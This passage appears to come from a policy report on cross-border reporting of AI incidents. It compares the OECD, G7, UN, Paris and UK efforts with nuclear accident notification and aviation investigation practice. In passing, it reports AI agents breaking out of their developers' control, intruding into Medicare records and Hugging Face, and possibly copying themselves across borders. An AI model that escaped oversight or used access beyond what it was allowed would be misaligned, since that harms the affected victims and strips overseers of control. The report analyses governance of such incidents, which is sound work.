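### What the OECD collects

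The OECD has done the most practical work on recording incidents. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor starts from a commercial service that scans the news. Software picks out articles that seem to describe something going wrong with AI and groups those about the same event. A language model then helps to classify each event as an incident or a hazard and to label the kind of harm and who suffered it. Anyone can search the records.

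The method is cheap and needs no company's cooperation, but it has several weaknesses:

- An event enters the monitor only after a journalist has written about it. For more than three months after the Medicare intrusion, there was nothing for the software to find.
- The news service has mainly covered articles in English, so a failure that only a local paper in Senegal or Vietnam reports is easy to miss.
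- Near misses rarely make the news at all.
- The number of records goes up when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the systems are no less reliable than before.

The last of these makes the monitor unreliable for tracking trends. For example, a jump in agent incidents after July 2026 could reflect more breakouts, more reporters looking for them, or both.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, which is essentially a template for an incident report. It has 29 fields under eight headings:

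| Heading | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description, date and similar basics |
| Harm details | Type of harm, how severe it was and its impact |
| People and planet | Who was affected, and which of the OECD's AI principles are at stake |
| Economic context | The industry in which it happened |
| Data and input | What the system learned from or received |
| AI model | What kind of model it was |
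| Task and output | What the system was doing, and how independently |
| Other information | Anything else |

Only seven of the template's fields are mandatory, and most of these cover basic facts about what happened and the harm it did. A country with a small regulator can therefore use the same template as the European Commission, but two complete reports may have very little in common beyond those seven answers.

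The template suits research better than emergencies. Services Australia would have wanted to know which pages the agent reached, when, and from which network addresses, but most of that would probably have to go under "description" or "other information". The framework also leaves each government to decide who must file a report, by when and to whom.

Countries seem slow to adopt the OECD's incident categories. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted its guidance on serious incidents to align with the OECD's work. But in July 2026, policy experts at a private meeting co-organised by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, were still discussing how to encourage countries to adopt the categories (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

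### The Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima process, which began under Japan's presidency. One of the code's eleven actions is to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents. In 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire that lets companies explain publicly how they follow the code. The first 20 organisations to answer included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

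One of the questionnaire's seven parts covers governance and incident management, but its questions are about a company's procedures. The answers can show that a developer has an incident team and a policy on whom to notify, but not how many incidents the team handled last year or how long victims waited to be notified. OpenAI had answered the questionnaire more than a year before its agents got into Hugging Face, but it still had no settled routine for handling alarming behaviour by its own agents.

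The OECD updated its questionnaire in May 2026, adding more sources of data. The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June, and Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' final texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process. Incident sharing was among the main AI topics in Évian, along with supply chains and infrastructure. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, but they don't seem to have reached any agreement on incidents.

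### Geneva and Shanghai

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. Participants in the Brookings meeting were fairly positive about it, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the rules. Others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

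The six months of consultation before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. For a government whose citizens have little internet access, getting them online is more pressing than preparing for an escaped AI agent. This makes it hard to win support at the UN for incident reporting unless it comes with practical help, such as training for the people who would receive the warnings.

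A 40-member scientific panel presented its first report to the Dialogue. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel could make good use of incident data if governments supplied it, but it does not receive or act on warnings.

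Two weeks later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. China first proposed it in 2025 and wants its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI, rather than an exclusive club. According to Tanner and colleagues, speakers at the Brookings meeting pointed out that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and thought the initiative was more about appearances than commitments. Members may well get training and cheap models, but nothing announced so far suggests that they would get incident reports from Chinese laboratories.

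The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. Several participants worried that the two projects together would lead other countries to think in terms of American and Chinese camps. In Geneva, the American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU speaker called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

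The divide matters for reporting because two countries hold most of the computing power used for AI. The UN panel estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Most serious incidents at frontier developers will therefore begin in one of these countries, and neither has promised to report such incidents to an international body.

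### Two declarations in the autumn

The summer's breakouts gave other governments a reason to try anyway. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among those that signed. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France and Japan were not on the first list. The signatories want governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

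The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (published by the Government of the Netherlands, 2026) goes into more detail on incidents. Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. Including companies is a clever way around the American government's absence, because they hold the information.

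The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They single out serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, and want companies and governments to share this information among themselves and with each other. The wording on setting up a system to do this is much weaker. The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", which commits them to little more than discussion.

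CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The criticism is fair, but parts of the declaration are new. The governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. They also promise whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation, which could reveal incidents that a company would rather not disclose.

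### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. He suggested that interested countries start a voluntary pilot. They would first agree on common incident categories and on what to record about each incident, and then find secure ways to collect and exchange the reports. They would consider anything larger only after testing this.

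Most of the reporting laws and channels discussed so far rely on reports from developers, whereas Wong wants to hear from users. Governments and businesses that run AI systems "encounter serious failures or near misses", he said, even when no actual harm has occurred (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). Many of these events fall outside existing reporting rules. If a nurse stops a hospital's AI assistant from ordering the wrong drug, no law discussed above would clearly require a report, even though hospitals in 20 other countries may be using the same model.

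A hospital that reports a fault in somebody else's product gives no secrets to a competitor in the AI race, so it should have less to lose by reporting than the developer does. It may still worry about lawsuits from patients or about a confidentiality clause in its contract.

The pilot would be much less useful against breakouts, because users can report only what they notice. Australia would have had nothing to report before OpenAI's email. Users also often could not explain a failure without the developer's logs. Singapore seems aware of this. Two weeks earlier, its national security minister, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore and several other countries had directly asked frontier developers for more transparency and cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

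Nobody has yet agreed to run the pilot. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway promised talks between experts from interested countries, but gave no timetable and did not announce that the pilot would go ahead. Wong also wants any exchange to respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. This condition will reassure participants, but it also gives each of them a way to justify withholding information.

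### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, No 10, sets out four guardrails:

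- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and "quick to report incidents".
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a committee of MPs that the proposals were meant to start a conversation, and that the independent experts could even work inside the laboratories (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). As an example of what reporting can reveal, he said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. No comparable official figure exists for agents that escape their developers' control.

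The announcement doesn't define an incident, set a deadline or name anyone to receive the reports. Some of these details may come soon. Burnham's government has asked the UK's AI Security Institute to help write new international standards, and the institute plans to publish details before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The institute has itself found "quick" reporting difficult. When its own test went wrong in July, it took six days to tell OpenAI that one of the company's models was involved.

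Britain also has no dedicated AI law. It plans to seek international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This is partly reasonable, since a British law would have limited reach over laboratories in California. But Britain would be more convincing in asking the rest of the G20 to make developers report quickly if it already required this itself.

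The United States is probably the biggest obstacle. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Washington might still accept a compact that creates no new institution, especially as Trump has spoken of "minimum guardrails". China's ambitions, lobbying by technology companies and a tight timetable are also obstacles, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Politico.

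### Why the efforts stall

Governments have created new forums faster than the forums have produced results. Canada alone takes part in at least seven: the OECD, the G7, the G20, the institutes' network, the UN Dialogue, the September Call and the Paris Declaration. None requires anyone to tell Canada if a foreign company's AI agent gets into Canadian tax records. Each new forum also needs diplomats and technical staff, which is manageable for Canada but much harder for Sierra Leone. Wong's advice to build on existing efforts instead of duplicating them seems sensible, though his own pilot would add another effort to the list.

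Distrust of binding rules also encourages vague wording. The United States and China have both backed summit statements only when those statements asked for very little. Incident reporting should be one of the easier things to agree on, since a country can tell others about a failure without regulating AI in any particular way. Tan Kiat How, a junior minister in Singapore, made much the same argument in September, when he named incident reporting as possible common ground between countries with different rules (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). But a promise to report is of little use to the recipient unless the sender has some obligation to keep it, and governments are wary of such obligations.

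Countries without a frontier developer are in the weakest position. An incident can harm them, but they have no company to question and few reports of their own to trade. Singapore has decided not to compete in building the largest models (MLex (2026)), which may help explain why it has put so much effort into international rules. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has called for an independent global watchdog with the power to audit AI systems (Zaidi (2026)).

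### Small coalitions or everyone

A small group can start sooner, agreeing on categories, trying them out and fixing what doesn't work without waiting for 193 governments. Its members are also more likely to trust each other with a description of an unrepaired flaw. Norway has said that frontier AI safety will be its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Even a modest group takes less effort than separate deals, since the 22 countries at Wong's meeting would need 231 bilateral arrangements to cover every pair.

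A coalition of willing countries may be home to hardly any of the companies with incidents to report. Without the United States and China, its members would mostly exchange users' reports and whatever developers chose to tell them. Signing up companies directly, as in Paris, helps only as long as the companies want to take part.

One argument for universal membership is that an AI agent looking for a way into a poorly protected server could end up in any country, and governments with small security teams are probably the least able to detect it by themselves. If only rich countries were members, they might learn of the intrusion and have no agreed way to warn the country affected. Universal membership would also give poorer countries a say in what counts as serious, which matters because damage that looks minor to an American company could shut down a small country's only payments system.

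However, a body with 193 member states would struggle to keep secrets, and some of those states run hacking operations, so developers would send it as little as possible. It would also need American and Chinese support to matter. Participants in the Brookings meeting doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. One participant thought the UN would do better to coordinate existing bodies than to create more.

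Much of this disagreement goes away if short warnings are sent separately from detailed reports, which can go first to countries that trust each other. A warning that an agent has been inside a government's network needs to reach only that government, which shouldn't have to join a reporting group to receive it. A list of emergency contacts for every country would cost very little and reveal no secrets. Getting whoever discovers an intrusion to use the list would be harder.

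## Nuclear accidents: notification after Chernobyl

In 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, governments agreed to a treaty on warning each other about nuclear accidents. Moscow had not disclosed the explosion until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Under the treaty, governments keep a worldwide list of emergency contacts. It is probably the closest existing model for warnings between governments about AI. The treaty has worked fairly well, but it has an advantage that an AI treaty would lack, because radiation drifts across borders and anyone with a detector can find it.

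### Sixty-eight hours

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 km away, measured rising radioactivity on colleagues walking through a routine monitor but could not find the source. Managers sent about 800 people to an assembly point 10 km away, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) states that the institute received reports at about 10 a.m. and that its task force met half an hour later.

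High readings soon came in from all along Sweden's east coast, which ruled out Forsmark as the source. Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout* how defence scientists worked out that the material came from a reactor and not a bomb. Wind calculations pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Within hours, Sweden knew there had been a serious accident at a Soviet reactor, but it first suspected a plant in Lithuania, which was much closer than Chernobyl.

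Time reported that Soviet officials spent six hours that Monday insisting that nothing had happened. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, a Moscow newsreader read out a four-sentence statement admitting that there had been an accident at Chernobyl and that a reactor was damaged. The statement included no date, radiation figures or advice.

The delay probably did limited harm in Sweden, where most dairy cows were still indoors for the winter. It was much worse for the people of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, who went about their business on Saturday. The authorities did not evacuate them until Sunday afternoon.

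Sweden's readiness was partly luck. In the late 1950s it had set up about 25 stations to measure fallout from nuclear weapons tests, rather than to detect an accident a neighbour was hiding, and it had kept them running after the tests moved underground.

### What the treaty requires

Delegates at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors civilian nuclear power, adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986. It took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

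Governments took far longer to agree on who should pay for an accident. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) reports that one set of improvements to the liability treaties, signed in 2004, took effect only in 2022. Governments may have agreed on notification faster because a promise to send a warning requires them to do very little until something goes wrong.

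The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets two conditions for the duty to notify. The accident must have released radioactive material, or be likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Because a likely release is enough, the treaty covers some events that have not yet harmed anyone.

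The government concerned then has to do two things:

- "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what has happened, when and where
- promptly send whatever it knows that could help those countries limit the damage, such as the probable cause, the amount and height of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps it is taking

The notifying state need only send the information it has at the time, but it must add more as the situation develops. A government therefore could not easily justify silence by saying, as OpenAI did over the Medicare intrusion, that it wanted to finish investigating first. The IAEA must pass the first warning on to all its members. Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all hours, unlike the public inbox that received OpenAI's email to Australia.

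The treaty's big gap is nuclear weapons. It covers military reactors, including those on submarines, but makes notification optional for other nuclear accidents, which governments "may notify". The lawyer Berthold Moser, in a collection from the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), calls this a regrettable omission and attributes it to nuclear-armed states' unwillingness to put their weapons under international rules. India complained about the omission when it signed the treaty.

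The treaty also sets no penalties. Two governments that disagree must first negotiate. After a year, either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of both when it joined. The treaty does make one provision for accidents that go unreported. If a country without nuclear facilities borders a nuclear state outside the treaty, it can ask the IAEA to look into setting up radiation monitoring there.

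### Learning from smaller failures

A treaty about releases that cross borders does not cover the faults that come before them. *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended widening the treaty to cover all nuclear incidents as well as accidents, but governments left incidents to separate systems.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why such systems matter. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to send customers new instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made much the same mistake,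 and part of the reactor core melted.

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience exists to share that sort of information between countries. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run it together. National coordinators submit reports on events at power plants, with lessons for others. The system received 258 reports in 2012–2014, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience from the IAEA/NEA* (2019), and 246 in the next three years, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system*. With about 440 reactors operating worldwide, that is roughly one report a year for every five reactors.

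According to GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, the number of reports a country sends is often out of proportion to the number of plants it runs because of local organisational problems. A country that sends few reports may therefore have few incidents, or it may be failing to report them.

Access to the full reports is restricted, mainly to regulators, operators and technical bodies. The public gets a summary of each three-year period, and the one for 2012–2014 came out in 2018. For one of the system's meetings, the IAEA (2022) invited industry to the discussion of recent events but kept the analytical sessions for the national coordinators. This secrecy makes it easier to describe a mistake frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the system works.

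The public does see ratings on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0, for a deviation with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island rates 5, because the core was badly damaged but little radiation escaped, and Chernobyl rates 7. The country where an event happens normally proposes the rating, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan gave one of the damaged reactors at Fukushima a provisional 4 on 12 March 2011, according to an IAEA (2011) update, but rated the accident 7 a month later.

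### Why operators let their rivals inspect them

American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends weeks at a plant watching people work, and INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5.

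The scores are confidential, but the chief executives learn them at a private meeting. An executive with a poor score therefore has to face the people whose business a bad accident would ruin. Insurance adds to this pressure, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses the scores to set premiums. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the owner's insurance will cover, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Gordon and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for computer security, in which each firm pays part of the others' losses.

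A court has also upheld INPO's confidentiality. INPO gave some of its reports on plant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, on condition that the commission did not publish them. A campaign group demanded copies, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could refuse, because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally release them.

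INPO's peer pressure seems to have worked much better once a regulator had shown that it would close a plant. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the regulator found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was the problem, and its top executives soon left.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) applied the same idea internationally. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded it in Moscow in May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Its reviews were voluntary at first, and no single regulator or insurer backs it. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the WANO member that ran Fukushima, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years. After the Fukushima accident, WANO's members agreed to a review of every plant at least once every four years.

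Governments also review each other's nuclear safety under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each party writes a report on its own safety for the others to question. Critics called the arrangement toothless and compared it unfavourably with aviation's rules, though later assessments have been more positive. At the 2005 meeting, the parties concluded that all those attending were complying. They may all have been complying, or governments may have been lenient because their own reports were also under review.

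American power companies could help each other run reactors safely through INPO without losing customers, because most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices. AI companies that copied INPO would lack this advantage, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers. But companies in both industries fear accidents at other companies in their field, and Anthropic listed such accidents as a risk in its share filing.

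### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the following days. The IAEA (2011) gave its board a detailed timeline of the first hours.

| Time on 11 March (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:46 | The earthquake strikes |
| 06:42 | The IAEA's seismic specialists warn its duty officer that four plants may be damaged |
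| 07:21 | The IAEA contacts Japan's nuclear regulator |
| 08:45 | The regulator's first message arrives and mentions only the Onagawa plant |
| 09:39 | The IAEA asks weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi |
| 09:45 | A second message from the regulator mentions Fukushima Daiichi |

Four hours is a large improvement on 68, especially for a country dealing with a tsunami. Three days later, confirmation of an explosion at the third reactor reached every contact point within about 45 minutes. But Japan could hardly have hidden a magnitude 9 earthquake. The IAEA made the first call and was already preparing for a release from Fukushima when the message naming the plant arrived.

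Japan was slower to explain how bad the damage was. TEPCO did not publicly confirm the meltdowns until May. In 2016, a panel appointed by TEPCO reported that the company's president had told staff in the first days to avoid the word "meltdown". A duty to notify can get an early warning out without producing a candid account of what went wrong.

According to a footnote in the IAEA's report, Japan supplied its information under the treaty's clause for voluntary notices. Japan therefore did not formally report the worst nuclear accident in 25 years under the mandatory part of the treaty, even though governments had written the treaty for such accidents.

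That choice mattered in April, when TEPCO released 10,393 tonnes of contaminated water into the Pacific. The water exceeded legal limits by about 100 times, according to *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated* (Maclean's), and South Korea and China complained that they had received no advance warning. Japan had told the IAEA and had briefed foreign diplomats in Tokyo a few hours beforehand. Japanese ministers said that the release did not violate the treaty (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world*, 2011). They had not contacted neighbours individually because the plant faces the open ocean and they expected no immediate contamination abroad. They may well have been right about the currents, but the country that released the water also decided whether the release mattered to other countries.

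### A cloud without an owner

In late September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* describes how the IAEA formally asked the monitoring networks for their measurements. The IAEA also asked 43 countries in the region whether they knew of an event that could explain the readings, and none did.

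Masson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* that the ruthenium release probably came from a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used nuclear fuel, possibly Russia's Mayak complex. They ruled out two early explanations, a crashed satellite and a source in Romania. They had more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News (*Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*).

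In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) compared an air filter from Vienna, used during the week of the cloud, with four filters from before and after it. They measured ruthenium's stable isotopes, versions of the element with different weights, whose proportions depend on the kind of reactor and how long the fuel was in use. The four other filters contained natural ruthenium. The ruthenium in the Vienna filter matched used fuel from a common type of Russian power reactor, mixed with a little natural ruthenium, and did not fit the production of plutonium for weapons.

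The evidence also suggests a motive for cutting corners. Mayak had a contract to make a very compact radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy, which required unusually fresh fuel, perhaps two years out of the reactor instead of the usual three. Hopp and colleagues think the release most likely happened while Mayak was doing that kind of work.

Russia has denied it throughout. Its state nuclear company reported no incidents at any of its sites that autumn, and a Russian expert argued that a leak at Mayak would have massively contaminated the soil around it. No other country has accepted responsibility either.

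Even if Mayak was the source, Russia might not have broken the treaty. The concentrations over most of Europe were far too low to hurt anyone, so a lawyer could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state. The monitoring network let governments quickly tell people they were not in danger, but it could not make anyone admit responsibility, and there was no penalty for keeping quiet.

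### Warnings between nuclear rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union were warning each other about military matters long before Chernobyl. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text, so the famous red telephone is a myth. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate accurately and think.

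The Washington–Moscow hotline had its first real test in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. The Soviet leadership could otherwise have mistaken them for an attack on its Arab allies. Moscow responded, which Beijing failed to do on several occasions when American officials called.

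An agreement of September 1971 added a duty for each side to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each side must also warn the other if its radars detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create such a risk. The threshold is so high that most accidents involving nuclear weapons would fall below it.

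The Soviet government changed its reporting habits after Chernobyl. On 3 October 1986, a week after governments adopted the notification treaty, an explosion near Bermuda crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan about it the next day, although American forces would probably have noticed a burning submarine on the surface anyway.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, exchange routine notices about missile launches, inspections and movements of weapons. Their staff work around the clock and use standard forms. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. Because officials send several messages a day, they are unlikely to find the equipment broken or nobody on duty in a crisis.

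Politics disrupted some of that traffic. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and stopped sending the notices the treaty required. The United States stopped sending most of its own that June. Both countries continued to announce long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024 Russia gave Washington about 30 minutes' warning before firing a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Launch notices probably survived because each government badly wants to keep the other from mistaking a test for an attack.

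A 2013 agreement also let the two governments use the centres to ask about dangerous cyber activity. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, and reportedly received a noncommittal reply. The channel was designed to clear up accidents and is of limited use when the other side acted deliberately.

A country can also receive a warning and fail to pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia and other countries in advance, but nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

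### What a detector can and cannot find

Fallout gives governments a strong reason to report nuclear accidents before other countries detect them, since a higher chance of detection makes silence less attractive in the sharing game. This incentive is weaker when the wind doesn't carry fallout across a border. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak and contaminated a large area, but the fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union. An exiled Soviet scientist revealed the accident in 1976, and the Soviet government acknowledged it in 1989.

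A government can also switch off some of the detectors. In August 2019, an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. Over the next few days, several monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data to the international network that detects nuclear tests. Russia said that sharing the data was voluntary.

AI incidents sometimes leave traces, as the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki posts did. But several victims in 2026 noticed nothing until the developer told them, and an agent that misbehaves only inside a company's network may leave no evidence outside it.

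AI incidents are also harder to trace to their source. Physicists could match the ruthenium to a type of reactor because fission leaves isotopes in proportions that are hard to fake, and only a few places reprocess such fuel. An AI agent can work through rented servers and stolen passwords, and the best evidence of which model was involved is usually in the developer's logs, if the developer kept them.

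AI incidents also leave less time to warn other countries. The cloud from Chernobyl took about two days to reach Sweden, so even a warning on Saturday evening would have been useful. An AI agent could copy itself abroad in seconds, so a warning would more often help the recipient clean up than prepare.

Sweden had been running its radiation monitoring stations for more than 25 years when the notification treaty came into force. Governments negotiating over AI incidents have nothing comparable yet, so they depend much more on what the responsible company or country tells them. Governments could build better detectors for AI incidents, and some of the evidence already exists in the records of cloud providers and the victims' own networks.

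## Aviation: protected reports and independent investigation

Civil aviation's rules oblige a government to find the cause of an accident and publish it. The nuclear treaty does not, though it obliges a government to warn other countries. Pilots, controllers and mechanics also report near misses through separate, confidential systems. These reports matter because crashes are too rare for anyone to learn much from them alone. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, among 38.7 million flights in 2025.

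### Who investigates a crash

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the basic treaty on international flying. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, keeps the treaty's technical rules in annexes. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes runs the investigation, unless it delegates this to another country. The countries of the aircraft's registration, airline, design and manufacture may each appoint a representative.

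If a Kenyan airline's Boeing crashed in India, India would lead the investigation. Kenya and the United States would take part, probably with Boeing engineers among the American advisers. A country whose citizens died could also send an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, this expert may visit the site, see the facts India has released and receive the final report. Australia had no comparable right while OpenAI was investigating the Medicare intrusion.

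The lead country must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days, though ICAO lets it keep that report confidential. It later sends a draft of the final report to the other participating countries for comment. It should publish the final version within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, it must issue a public progress statement on each anniversary of the crash.

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) states that the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. A mechanic who fitted the wrong part is more likely to admit it to someone who isn't building a case against them. IATA and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) adds that the investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own mistakes may have contributed to the accident. The authority must also secure the wreckage and other evidence.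 The METR and Redwood investigators, by contrast, depended on OpenAI for their data.

### How often the reports appear

Many governments publish accident reports late or not at all. IATA (2023) found that only 96 of 214 investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2022 met the treaty's requirements, and 31 final reports had come out within a year. That count slightly overstates the problem, because some of the accidents were only months old at the time. IATA's 2025 safety report found that governments had completed 63% of 203 investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023.

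The rate varies by region, from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19% in Africa. Some governments lack money and trained investigators. *Driving Safety*, a 2025 submission to ICAO from IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, which represent airlines, manufacturers and pilots, suggests that these governments pool their resources in regional bodies. It also criticizes the fact that some investigators still answer to a transport ministry, a justice ministry or the aviation regulator.

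Poverty can't explain every missing report. A China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people. Three years later, when the airlines took their complaint to ICAO, FlightGlobal listed the crash among the accidents without a final report. China's regulator has said that releasing the findings could endanger national security. A high completion rate also doesn't prove that the reports are candid, since a government can publish an evasive report on time.

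### When prosecutors want the evidence

Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions outside the investigation. A national authority can still release a recording if it decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to that investigation and future ones. Annex 19, on safety management, requires governments to set up compulsory and voluntary reporting systems. It extends similar protection to the reports, with exceptions for conduct such as gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

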